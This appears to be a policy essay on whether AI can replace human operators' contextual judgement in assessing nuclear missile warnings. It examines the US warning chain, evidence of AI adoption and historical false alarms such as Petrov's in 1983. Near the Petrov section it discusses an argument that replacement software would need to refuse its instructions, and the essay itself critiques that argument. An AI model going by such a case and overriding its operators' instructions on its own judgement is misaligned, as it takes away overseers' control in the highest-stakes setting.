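# Can AI supply the contextual judgement of human operators in nuclear command and control?

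## What happens when a missile warning arrives, and where does AI come in?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links through which leaders receive warning of a nuclear attack and direct nuclear forces. Its early-warning system is made up of the satellites, radars and computers that detect missile launches and report them to human assessors, who have to work out what each report means. Some reports are ambiguous signals, meaning they fit both an attack and an innocent or technical cause.

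The meaning of a missile warning often depends on facts outside the signal, such as how tense relations are, what the other side's doctrine would lead it to do, whether technicians worked on a radar the night before, and whether a scheduled exercise explains the launch. Contextual judgement means using such knowledge to interpret the signal. Many experts say that trained officers can do this and that artificial intelligence (AI) cannot, or cannot yet. The claim matters in practice now because the United States is rebuilding its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems while its armed forces are adopting AI in many other kinds of work.

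### From the sensor to the president

Public sources describe the American warning chain more fully than any other. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the think tank Federation of American Scientists, follows that chain through an imagined Russian first strike.

Hays expects the first indication of an attack to come from the satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System, whose sensors can detect the hot exhaust of a rising missile from orbit. Radars on the ground can then confirm that a solid object is in flight and track where it is going, by sending out radio waves and measuring the echo. Three large radars, at Clear in Alaska, Pituffik in Greenland and Fylingdales in Britain, cover the shortest flight paths over the Arctic, and others on Cape Cod and in California scan for missiles from submarines.

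Under the rule of dual phenomenology, two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar, must both confirm an attack. The rule exists because one innocent cause will rarely trigger a false alarm in both. For example, sunlight glinting off cloud can look like missile exhaust to an infrared sensor, but there is no missile for radar to track. Officers may raise the alarm before both sensors have confirmed an attack, and Hays thinks the infrared satellites alone might be enough to wake the president.

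Dual phenomenology does little to protect against a fault in a computer that handles the data from both sensors. It also delays confirmation, because a radar cannot detect a missile until the missile has climbed above the horizon. For missiles from the south, radar confirmation might come late or not at all, because the United States closed its south-facing radars in Texas and Georgia. Hays notes that the closures left the country more exposed to missiles from that direction.

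Computers then combine the sensor data and try to separate real launches from decoys, atmospheric effects and false alarms planted by an intruder. Officers on duty assess the result and bring in their seniors through a series of conference calls. In the early calls, participants evaluate the warning data. If the evidence of a launch strengthens, they hold a missile attack conference to confirm the details and coordinate a response. In a final round of calls, they oversee the sending of orders. The calls link the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Pentagon's command centre and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is in charge of American nuclear forces. Each call follows a script so that participants pass on what matters, record decisions and complete the checks.

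Only the president can order a nuclear strike. To do so, he identifies himself with codes from a card he carries or keeps nearby, and chooses among options that planners prepared in advance or adapted to the crisis.

For an attack from another continent, all of this has to fit into 15 to 30 minutes. For missiles fired from submarines or from within the region, and for hypersonic weapons, Hays gives "only minutes". He does not divide the total among the steps, but they all draw on it, so the longer the assessors take, the less time the president has.

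How much rests on the assessment of a warning depends on when the president means to respond. Launch on warning means launching a retaliatory strike on sensor evidence, before any enemy warhead has exploded. The alternatives are to wait for the first explosions or to absorb the whole attack before responding. The United States does not disclose which it would choose, and Hays reports that its plans contain elements of all three. If the president waits for explosions, their absence will show that the warning was false. Launching on warning removes that check, and land-based missiles cannot be called back or disabled once launched.

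Shanahan (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that launch on warning can leave leaders only minutes to decide, while other situations may allow days or weeks. A judgement about context is easier to make and check in days than in minutes, whether a person or an AI system makes it.

### Detection, assessment and decision

Handling a missile warning involves three tasks that discussions of AI often conflate: detecting an object and how it is moving, assessing whether it is part of an attack, and deciding what to do about it. The dispute over contextual judgement is about assessment.

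Hays's scenario shows that detecting a signal can be much easier than assessing what it means. Diplomacy between Russia and NATO has collapsed, Russia has dispersed its mobile missiles, and intruders are probing military networks. Satellites then register heat consistent with launch preparations, and the radar at Clear picks up stronger reflections than usual over the Arctic. The heat and the reflections are real, but nobody has launched anything, and the officers do not know whether an attack is beginning. The same readings in a quiet month would probably worry them much less. In a well-known real case from 1983, the Soviet officer on duty judged a satellite alarm to be false.

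Official categories do not treat assessment as a separate task. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review lists "detection, warning, and attack characterization" as a single function of NC3, which joins assessment to detection. American doctrine on nuclear command, as Shanahan summarises it, separates monitoring the situation from making decisions but uses the word "assessment" in defining both. A promise to keep machines out of the decision therefore leaves open whether they may do the assessing, and under the doctrine's wording, part of the assessing belongs to the decision.

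*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes current American warning systems as semi-automated. Machines detect and track possible launches, and human operators interpret the incoming data.

### Three kinds of software

"AI" covers programs that work in very different ways, and the claim that AI lacks context means something different for each.

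The oldest kind follows fixed rules. A programmer specifies in advance what should raise an alert, for example a heat source above a certain brightness that moves in a certain way. Engineers can inspect the rules and predict what the program will do, but the program can't respond to circumstances that no rule covers. American missile warning has used this general sort of automation from the start. Hays traces it from the first early-warning radars, whose computers filtered cluttered echoes because unaided operators could not, to the satellites of the 1970s, which automatically picked out missile plumes from the background.

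A classifier is a system that sorts inputs into categories. A machine learning classifier derives its settings from examples, called training data, rather than from rules written by hand. Given enough recorded tracks that people have labelled as missiles or as something else, it learns to separate the two. Agahi describes a case from 2024, when the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to reduce the number of false missile tracks. The software used an object's speed, shape and altitude, among other information, to estimate whether the object was a missile. This is useful for detection, but flight measurements contain no information about a diplomatic breakdown or an announced test. A classifier that uses only these measurements cannot take either into account, however accurate it is.

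Language models are the newest kind. They are trained on large amounts of text, and they can produce text and reason over material that a user gives them. Their general knowledge of history, doctrine and past crises comes from the training data, but the day's news has to be supplied through the context window, the limited amount of material that a model can take into account at one time. In principle, an officer could give a language model the sensor report, the exercise calendar, the maintenance log and the latest intelligence summary together. A program that accepts only radar tracks can't use that background information, so an argument that was sound against older software may not apply to language models.

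The distinction also probably explains much of an apparent contradiction about how much AI is already in use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a workshop of 30 specialists and officials, who understood AI to be part of American nuclear command already, mainly in early warning and signal processing. Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, wrote seven months after the workshop that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. The workshop report counts rule-based programs as "classic AI", and says that American warning systems use them to combine data from several command centres. It says only that the United States is "likely exploring" machine learning, and that the use of generative AI, which includes language models, is unclear.

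### What is known in late 2026

STRATCOM's statements favour AI but give little detail. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, told a Senate subcommittee that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", under human authority. In his written statement, which Hays reproduces, Cotton also saw opportunities to move towards adopting AI in "the nuclear systems architecture". That is hard to reconcile with Shanahan's finding of no evidence of intent, unless the word "directly" in Shanahan's sentence excludes the uses Cotton had in mind.

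Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has spoken in similar terms. He said in June that AI lets his staff "accelerate decision loops" faster than America's adversaries can, according to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans faster and sooner with AI* (2026). In the same interview, as relayed by Puresource News, he added that the command would be very deliberate about the technology it uses in its nuclear capabilities and would keep a human in the loop. In August he told the command's annual symposium that the Pentagon was modernising NC3 and integrating AI and autonomous systems, Salem reported in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*. None of these remarks identifies a warning system that uses AI or describes what the AI does there. STRATCOM also works outside the nuclear mission, so a general statement about faster decisions may have little to do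 with missile warning.

The most concrete public document covers a system adjacent to NC3. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology for the armed forces, invited companies to propose software that identifies space and missile threats. The *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* is to combine live video, satellite images, radar and other sensor data with classified intelligence reports. It should show results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. Its alerts must carry a confidence score, and the unit wants outputs to show the reasoning behind them and the origin of their data. The alerts are to serve three arrangements: an analyst takes part in each step, a person supervises, or the process is automated.

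Two of these requirements go beyond detection. The software should assign events to "specific threat actors, platforms, or patterns", which is a step towards interpreting them, and it should take in intelligence reports, the kind of background that officers use. The Defense Innovation Unit therefore wants a machine to do at least part of an assessment. Its project description does not mention nuclear command, however, and Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) presents the project as help for missile defence crews, who must decide quickly where to use scarce interceptors. Agahi cites the project as a sign of where nuclear early warning could go. That inference is fair, because the same satellites and radars can serve both missile defence and nuclear early warning, but a request for proposals shows only what the buyer wants.

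Specialists disagree about how far AI has entered nuclear systems. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who wrote an influential article on AI and nuclear stability in 2024, told War on the Rocks (2026) in June that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Work continues, for instance on the cybersecurity of NC3, but they think the department is focused on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office functions. Three months later, Isabelle Williams wrote in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that AI is already beginning to enter parts of the nuclear enterprise. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with a former White House arms control director, also lists early warning among the places that AI is "starting to creep into".

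The two positions are closer than they sound. Scharre and Depp describe the Pentagon's priorities. Williams counts intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support (software that gathers, sorts or assesses information for a person who keeps the formal decision), and most of these lie around the warning system, not inside it. Intelligence analysis is on both lists. Shanahan had already called this indirect route "all but certain". It matters a good deal for contextual judgement because, if an officer's sense of the political situation comes from a briefing that a language model helped to write, AI has shaped the context even though it played no part in the alarm. Shanahan adds that the people at the end of the chain may not know this.

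Old equipment has slowed the direct adoption of AI. The workshop participants thought much of the American system was too old to run current AI, and they knew of no agreed US guidance for deciding where to use it. They were comfortable with AI in early warning as long as it meant older software that merges streams of data. They worried more about using it for analysis that supports a rapid decision, when nobody has time to check the output. Assessing a missile warning closely fits that description.

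They also disagreed about whether AI would give leaders more time, the main benefit its advocates promise. Hays argues that well-designed AI could make warning data clearer and more certain, leaving time for a longer conference with more people. Some at the workshop feared that fast analysis would instead encourage leaders to decide quickly and speed up the whole conflict. No public test provides evidence for either view.

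Much remains secret, including the directives under which the government certifies a system for nuclear use, its strategy for responding to an attack, and official details of its alert levels. NC3 is also very large. It has more than 200 programmes, according to the workshop report, and Shanahan says the Air Force alone has over 100 systems. The lack of public evidence that AI helps assess missile warnings is therefore only weak evidence that it does not. Even less is public about other nuclear states.

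### Three claims in one

Agahi writes that AI may be good at detecting launches, but that telling whether a launch is a real threat requires an understanding of the political and military context that AI systems "may lack". Shanahan makes a much stronger claim, listing contextual understanding, along with common sense, causal reasoning and moral judgement, among the human qualities that "cannot be replicated by machines".

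Both statements could rest on any of three separate claims, and the evidence for each is different.

AI that learns from examples has no sensor recordings of a real nuclear missile attack, because no country has ever suffered one. Herbert Lin, a scholar of technology and security, has made a similar argument. The difficulty is most serious for classifiers. Serving officers have never seen such an attack either, so they prepare with exercises and simulations. The Defense Innovation Unit likewise counts it in a bidder's favour if the software can use synthetic data.

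Another problem is that AI is not given the background information that a human officer has. An officer arrives on shift having read the news and heard a briefing, and may know from colleagues that a contractor has been replacing parts. Software has only the information that someone has connected it to or typed in. If this were the only problem, engineers and security officials could in principle solve it by supplying more information. The open questions would then be how much of an officer's knowledge anyone can write down, and whether it would reach the software in time.

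The remaining claim is that AI lacks the ability to use background information even when it has it. More data would not fix this, because a machine could have the exercise calendar and still fail to recognise that the exercise explains the alarm, or give the calendar far too much weight.

Agahi's "may lack" is compatible with all three without committing her to any. Shanahan's "cannot be replicated" only makes sense as a claim about the faculty, and he states it as a conviction at the end of his article, with no test to support it. Earlier in the article he makes a more modest complaint, that the language models of 2025 were too "brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis in support of nuclear decisions. Better models could overcome those weaknesses, but if his stronger claim is true, no improvement would give them the faculty. He also expects AI to match or exceed people in more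 and more national security work, so he is treating contextual understanding as an exception. A fair test would give a machine and a group of trained officers the same alarms and the same background, and compare their judgements.

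## How have trained operators judged false alarms?

Without such a test, the case for human judgement rests on history, especially five false alarms between 1960 and 1995 in which people had to work out whether a nuclear attack was under way. The declassified records give only mixed support to writers' frequent claim that these episodes prove trained people understand context. In several cases, officers found the error by comparing one instrument with another, which takes no knowledge of politics or doctrine.

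### Greenland, October 1960

On 5 October 1960, a new early-warning radar at Thule (now Pituffik) in Greenland reported dozens of approaching Soviet missiles to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that assesses such warnings. According to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, NORAD went to its highest level of alert, and officials later traced the alarm to the moon rising over Norway.

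A radar measures an object's distance by timing the echo. An echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds to return, much longer than one from a missile, and the designers had not allowed for such a delay. The computer treated these late echoes as prompt ones from something much closer.

Histories of the episode usually credit Air Marshal Roy Slemon, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, with the decisive question. He asked where Nikita Khrushchev was, and learned that the Soviet leader was in New York for a session of the United Nations. Moscow was unlikely to attack the United States while Khrushchev was there. This is a clear example of contextual judgement, because radar could not have supplied that fact. It is harder to say how much the question contributed to recognising the false alarm. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), an introduction to declassified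 records on false warnings, mentions the moon echoes but says only that people quickly understood the report to be false.

### Test data on live screens, November 1979

Early on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado showed a mass Soviet missile attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon's command centre and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles. Software that simulated a Soviet attack was running as a test of NORAD's computers, and its output somehow crossed into the live warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. Many accounts say that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion.

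The simulation fooled people at first. Defense Secretary Harold Brown reported on the incident to President Carter, and Odom (1979) forwarded the report to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, in *NORAD False Alarm*. Brown wrote that NORAD's staff could not immediately identify the display as spurious and properly began the procedures for a mass raid. An officer at the Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference, the emergency call one level below the conference that includes the president.

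Officials discovered the error because the satellites and some of the radars sent their data straight to the other headquarters as well as to NORAD. Within 60 seconds, officials at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies that a real mass attack could not have produced. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the satellites showed no launches and the radars had detected nothing, though both were working normally. In less than six minutes, the officials in the conference concluded that the attack was not real.

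Brown praised the "good judgment" of the people involved, but every specific reason he gave for their conclusion was a mismatch between instruments. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that officers were sceptical from the start because tension with Moscow was low. The National Security Archive describes relations at the time as already difficult. Both descriptions could be right, since relations can be poor without any sign of approaching war. If low tension helped, it probably made officers more willing to look for a fault, and the sensor data then gave them grounds to declare one.

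In those six minutes, ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Robert Gates, a former member of the National Security Council staff, later described what Brzezinski had told him about that night. An aide woke Brzezinski with news of about 250 missiles, called again to say 2,200, and called a third time to cancel the warning, one minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone Carter. If Gates and Brown are both right, officers at the warning centres had serious doubts within a minute, but the White House did not hear of them for several more minutes.

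Brown's main remedy was to forbid anyone to connect the test computer to the warning system without telling everyone concerned, so that officers would have the background knowledge they had lacked. A similar fault still occurred four months later, during a test of a radar not yet in service. The computer matched a simulated target to a real one, and NORAD convened a conference one minute after the simulation began. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980), the staff exactly followed the directives for simulations and for reporting confidence, so in this case they dealt with the error by following written procedure.

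### A failed chip, June 1980

At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, which had no indication of any launch, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two senators who investigated for the Senate (Hart and Goldwater, 1980). SAC's duty controller nevertheless sent the bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft and had them start the engines. His instructions were to alert those forces on any indication of an attack.

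NORAD and the Pentagon, with help from outside computer and communications experts, traced the false numbers to a faulty circuit in communications equipment. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines worked, with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go. The circuit randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s, differently for each command post. NORAD's own staff had no screen showing what their equipment was sending.

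Air Force personnel told the senators that all the command posts recognised the data as erroneous within minutes, for three reasons: the sensors had detected no missiles, the command posts were receiving significantly different numbers, and the numbers did not follow any sequence that a real missile launch would produce. A fairly simple program could make the first two checks by comparing the sensors with the display and one display with another. The third reason draws on the officers' idea of how an attack would unfold, so it comes closer to contextual judgement.

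The incident continued after the error was recognised. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the morning from declassified documents, some of which give conflicting times. NORAD told SAC at 2:28 that no sensor had detected anything. SAC's screens then filled with 2,020 land-based missiles, and at 2:37 the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles from submarines. The Pentagon's duty officer convened a first conference at 2:39, and NORAD assessed the information as false a minute later. At 2:49 the duty officer raised the call to a threat assessment conference anyway, which caused the Pacific Command's airborne command post to take off. SAC ended its alert at 2:58, 33 minutes after the first false reading.

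Hart and Goldwater explained the escalation as a way to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig calls that explanation "way too generous". In his view, the officers gave great weight to a screen of random numbers even though they had the satellite and radar data in front of them. He attributes this to their checklists, which covered how to respond to a number on a screen but included no way to say that they did not trust it. He concludes that having a human in the loop guarantees nothing.

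The events of 6 June support him. NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration as on 3 June, hoping to reproduce the fault and find it. When the false missiles appeared again, SAC sent its crews to start their engines and kept its alert going for 17 minutes, until about 13 minutes after the conference had ended. SAC's officers responded this way even though they had seen the same kind of error three days earlier, which is the kind of background knowledge that should have changed how they read the alarm.

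Hart and Goldwater defended SAC's reaction as prudent, because bombers have only minutes to escape an attack and starting their engines does not commit anyone to war. They also denied that the United States had come anywhere near launching weapons. Officials from the GAO, the auditing office of Congress, told a committee in 1985 that the forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The two assessments are compatible if the GAO meant steps such as launching aircraft, since a nuclear launch would still have required a decision by the president.

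Afterwards, the military turned much of what the officers had done into rules and software. NORAD added programs that checked whether an outgoing message matched what had gone into the system. SAC told its duty officer that, under most conditions, he should compare NORAD's figures with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

### Petrov, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre near Moscow receiving the satellites' data. The alert had the system's highest confidence level, and his instructions were to report it immediately, according to the Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb*. Petrov judged that it was false. The satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off high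 cloud as missile exhaust.

No official Soviet inquiry is public. A retired Soviet general first described the incident in the 1990s, and most of the detail comes from interviews Petrov gave long afterwards. He told the *Washington Post* in 1999 that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, which he knew was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. By his account in 1999, he decided in about five minutes.

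These reasons are not equally strong. The number of missiles was a strategic reason for doubt, because a country that attacks first wants to destroy as much of the other side's forces as it can, and five missiles would leave most of them intact. The lack of radar confirmation proved little at that moment, because missiles from America would not yet have risen above the radars' horizon. It became good evidence only as time passed and the radars still detected nothing.

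Petrov's distrust of the satellites came from his training. He was an engineer who worked on the system's software and procedures and only occasionally served as duty officer. He told the BBC in 2013 that the computer's high confidence level had made him suspicious. A detection had to pass almost 30 levels of checks, and he doubted that a real one could have passed them all under the conditions that night. Someone who knew only what the screen was supposed to mean would have had no reason to find that level suspicious.

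The political situation, however, gave Petrov more reason than usual to believe the alarm. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and Soviet leaders feared an American attack. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) describes a secret American review from 1990, which concluded that the United States may have "inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger". Petrov was right because he gave more weight to what he knew about nuclear strategy and his own equipment than to these tensions.

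Accounts differ on what Petrov did next. The Irregular Warfare Center writes that he telephoned army headquarters to report a malfunction. The World Economic Forum (2018) writes that he reported a false alarm, and that the officer who took the call passed the message upwards without asking for an explanation. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says that he did not report the alert up the chain of command. Most detailed accounts say he made a call, and if he did, his superiors received his interpretation along with the alarm. Accounts also differ on why he was reprimanded. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) says it was for not following protocol, while Petrov told interviewers that his superiors faulted him for leaving the duty log blank.

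Petrov told the BBC that he had put the odds of a false alarm at about even, and had felt certain only some 23 minutes later, when no missile had landed.

Sources also disagree about whether a launch would have followed if Petrov had reported an attack. The Irregular Warfare Center says that, given the politics of 1983, Soviet retaliation "would have been almost certain". Russia's mission to the United Nations rejected that idea in 2006, saying that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would decide to use nuclear weapons on data from a single source, and that radars, satellites and intelligence would all have had to agree. The mission had an interest in making the Soviet system look safe, but the rule it described is ordinary dual phenomenology. The radars would have continued to show nothing, and officers senior to Petrov would have known that. A report of an attack would have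 removed one barrier and put frightened leaders under severe time pressure, but the public evidence is too weak to call retaliation "almost certain".

Nathan Orlando argues in *Survival* (2026) that the safeguard was Petrov's departure from his instructions. If he is right, an officer who knew everything Petrov knew but obeyed would not have been a safeguard, and anyone who wants to replace an officer like Petrov with software has to ask whether the software could refuse its instructions. The argument fits 1983 well, provided that Petrov's instructions did require him to report the alarm as genuine. It also fits June 1980, when SAC's officers followed their instructions and started aircraft engines in response to a false warning of incoming missiles.

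Still, disobedience is a poor safeguard. Petrov told the BBC that his colleagues were professional soldiers with a purely military education, and that they would have raised the alarm had they been on duty. If he was right, the outcome depended on who was on duty. Freedom to ignore instructions would also let an officer dismiss a real attack. SAC responded in 1980 by rewriting the instructions to require a comparison with the sensors, and a similar rule at Petrov's command centre might have led an obedient officer to the same conclusion as Petrov.

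### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a large rocket from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. On Russian radars, the launch looked like the opening phase of an American nuclear attack, according to the Arms Control Association. Analysts have suggested that the Russians feared a single missile from a submarine, meant to explode high above the country and blind its radars before the main strike. President Boris Yeltsin said afterwards that the launch had led him to activate the mobile system he would use to command nuclear forces. How seriously he took the threat is still disputed.

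Norway had notified Moscow of the launch weeks in advance, but the notice, which fully explained the signal, never reached the radar crews. These trained operators did not get the background information they needed, the same problem that seemed, in the dispute about AI, to be a weakness of machines.

Continued tracking resolved the 1995 alarm. Within minutes (fewer than ten by most accounts), the radars showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia, and it came down in the sea near Spitsbergen. Petrov's rule about numbers would have helped little. He took the five missiles reported in 1983 as a sign of a false alarm, but the lone rocket in 1995 was alarming because it could have been the start of a larger attack.

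| Alarm | What the system reported | What exposed the error | How long it took | What did the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, 1960 | Dozens of Soviet missiles | Khrushchev was in New York, by the usual account | Quickly; no agreed figure | Political knowledge, to an uncertain extent |
| NORAD, 1979 | A mass Soviet attack | Satellites and radars showed nothing | Doubts in 1 minute, settled in under 6 | Cross-check |
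| NORAD, 3 June 1980 | 2, then 200, then 2,020 missiles | Sensors showed nothing, displays disagreed, numbers followed no pattern | Recognised within minutes, over after 33 | Mostly cross-check |
| Soviet satellites, 1983 | Five American missiles | Too few missiles, new system, no radar confirmation | About 5 minutes | Petrov's judgement |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | A possible American missile | The rocket's path led away from Russia | Probably under 10 minutes | Continued tracking |

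### How often warnings needed assessment

The famous alarms were a tiny part of operators' work. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, reproduces NORAD's counts of the conferences that American officers held about missile warnings.

| Year | Routine conferences | Conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
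| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Over the seven years, officers held 999 conferences on possible threats. Only six warnings went on to a threat assessment conference, and none went further. Hart and Goldwater found that no missile attack conference, the next level up, had ever met. The table shows no threat assessment conferences after 1980.

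Marsh warned against treating the rising numbers as a sign that the system was failing. The sensors had become more sensitive, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had changed the criteria for calling a conference. A change in procedure also helps to explain the zeros for threat assessment conferences after 1980. By 1985, if the sensor site did not confirm a launch, NORAD's commander would probably stop and look for a fault. Earlier practice had been to call a threat assessment conference first.

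Marsh treats all six of those conferences as false alarms, but the details for 1979 and 1980 vary more. The computer faults of November 1979 and June 1980 led to two of them. On 3 October 1979 a radar in Oregon picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit and reported it as a submarine-launched missile. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) reports that William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, took the call at four in the morning, found it "chilling", and wondered what to do with the four or five minutes that seemed to remain.

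In March 1980, Soviet forces set off a warning when they fired four missiles from near the Kuril Islands as part of their training. Launches from that area were not unusual, but Odom (1980) told Brzezinski in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that one missile might land in a zone that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Cross-checking sensors could not have dismissed this warning, because the missiles were real. The officers had to work out where the missiles were going, and it helped to know that the Soviet Union regularly trained near the Kurils.

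These methods are less useful when there is less time to apply them. Marsh calculated that a president who waited for a second type of sensor to confirm a submarine-launched missile would have two and a half minutes to choose a response in the best case and none in the worst. The conference of November 1979 needed almost six minutes to reach a firm conclusion. That would have left the president most of the available time in an attack by land-based missiles, but would have used nearly all of it if the missiles had been fired from close to the coast.

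### Two cases that went wrong

The nuclear record can only contain near misses that ended well. If an officer had mistaken the moon for an attack and his country had launched its missiles, there might be no archive in which to study his reasoning. The record may therefore overstate how good human judgement is. No attack ever came, so a rule of dismissing every alarm would have been right every time, but it would also have dismissed a real attack. Correct dismissals alone cannot show whether operators were skilled, lucky or in the habit of disbelieving alarms.

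Some comparable failures outside nuclear warning are documented. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner was climbing along a civil air route and transmitting a civilian identification code, and the ship's computers recorded both facts correctly. But men in the control room reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and linked it to a code that Iranian fighters used.

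The crew knew the context. Their ship was in a gun battle with Iranian boats, intelligence reports had warned of attacks around the American holiday on 4 July, and Iran had moved fighters to the airport from which the airliner took off. A sailor looked for the flight in a timetable of commercial traffic and missed it. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the aircraft. The Navy's investigation, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major part. The crew's background knowledge led them to expect a fighter, and they interpreted the data to fit that expectation.

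The Vincennes case is evidence against treating contextual judgement as a protection in itself. Knowing Khrushchev's whereabouts helped Slemon recognise a false alarm, but the Vincennes crew knew a good deal about Iranian intentions, and that knowledge made a harmless aircraft look hostile to them. The background to a real nuclear crisis would probably resemble the Gulf in 1988 more than New York in 1960. According to the National Security Archive, Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied the American alarms, similarly worried that officials might have been jumpier and launched the bombers if there had been serious political tension with Moscow, or if Soviet missile tests had coincided with the computer faults.

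On 13 January 2018, a warning officer at Hawaii's emergency management agency sent a false alert to phones across the state during a drill, telling people that a ballistic missile was on its way and that they should take shelter. A supervisor had started the drill unannounced at shift change by playing a recording presented as a military message. The recording repeated the word "exercise" at the start and end, but the supervisor had departed from the approved script, and it also included the sentence "This is not a drill". The officer said he had heard only that sentence.

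The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting and emergency alerts, found that the other officers on duty had understood it was an exercise. A state inquiry reported that the man had confused drills with real events before. The state agency confirmed with the military within a few minutes that there was no missile, but it took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones because nobody had prepared one.

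The 2018 Hawaii false alarm also limits Orlando's argument, because a supervisor's departure from a script helped to start it, whereas a departure from instructions stopped the false alarm in 1983. The officer who sent the Hawaii message acted alone and did not have to ask a colleague or telephone the military first. The American nuclear alarms had gone through conference calls, where someone at another headquarters could check a different screen and disagree.

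### When expert intuition deserves trust

Psychologists have argued for decades over how far to trust experts who judge by feel. Daniel Kahneman documented errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied people such as fire commanders who make good decisions quickly. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, worked out where they agreed. They treat intuition as recognition, in which a cue prompts the person to recall an answer from memory. Such answers deserve trust only if the environment is regular enough for cues to predict outcomes and the person has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

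A fire commander who has entered hundreds of burning buildings can meet both conditions, while a pundit who forecasts world politics years ahead meets neither, however experienced he is. Kahneman and Klein also warn that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is correct, and that a professional can be skilled at some parts of a job and unskilled at others without noticing which are which.

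That last point matters for warning officers, whose job combines very different tasks. Ordinary missile launches give them plenty of practice. According to a Pentagon official in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fast Track For C3I*, there were typically 500 a year to observe and assess. The magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985) describes the routine. On each detected launch, NORAD's command director contacted the sensor sites at once and quickly told the other command posts whether the missile threatened North America. Once it came down, the officers soon learned whether they had been right. An experienced officer's sense that a launch looks like a normal test therefore meets the conditions about as well as a fire commander's sense of a burning floor.

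Operators had much less chance to learn from equipment faults. NORAD told Hart and Goldwater that computers or communications equipment sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year, and before June 1980 nobody kept records of it. An officer might serve a whole tour without seeing the same fault twice. On 28 May 1980, six days before the first June alarm, the failing circuit had already made two displays show thousands of missiles for a few seconds. Podvig notes that the command posts called no conference and apparently treated the error as one of the rare random failures.

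No officer has ever seen a real nuclear attack, so nobody can have learned to recognise one through feedback. The politics of nuclear crises also lacks the regularity that Kahneman and Klein require, since there have been few such crises and each was different. By their standard, Petrov's gut feeling deserved little trust. The reasons he could put into words were better grounds for his judgement, because another officer could have examined them and looked for evidence against them.

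Exercises only partly fill the gap. They give officers practice and feedback, but the feedback shows whether an officer has recognised the designers' idea of an attack, and a real enemy might do something else. Hart and Goldwater raised a related doubt after noticing an "air of confusion" among the command posts in June 1980. The officers had been good at spotting false data, but the events of that month could not show whether they could have recognised a real attack if stray data had come first.

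Training on simulations can also produce false alarms that look real. In November 1979, software written to imitate a real attack put a false one on NORAD's screens. Knowing what an attack should look like didn't help the officers in Colorado, because the picture matched it, so they had to find out whether the satellites and radars had detected the missiles too.

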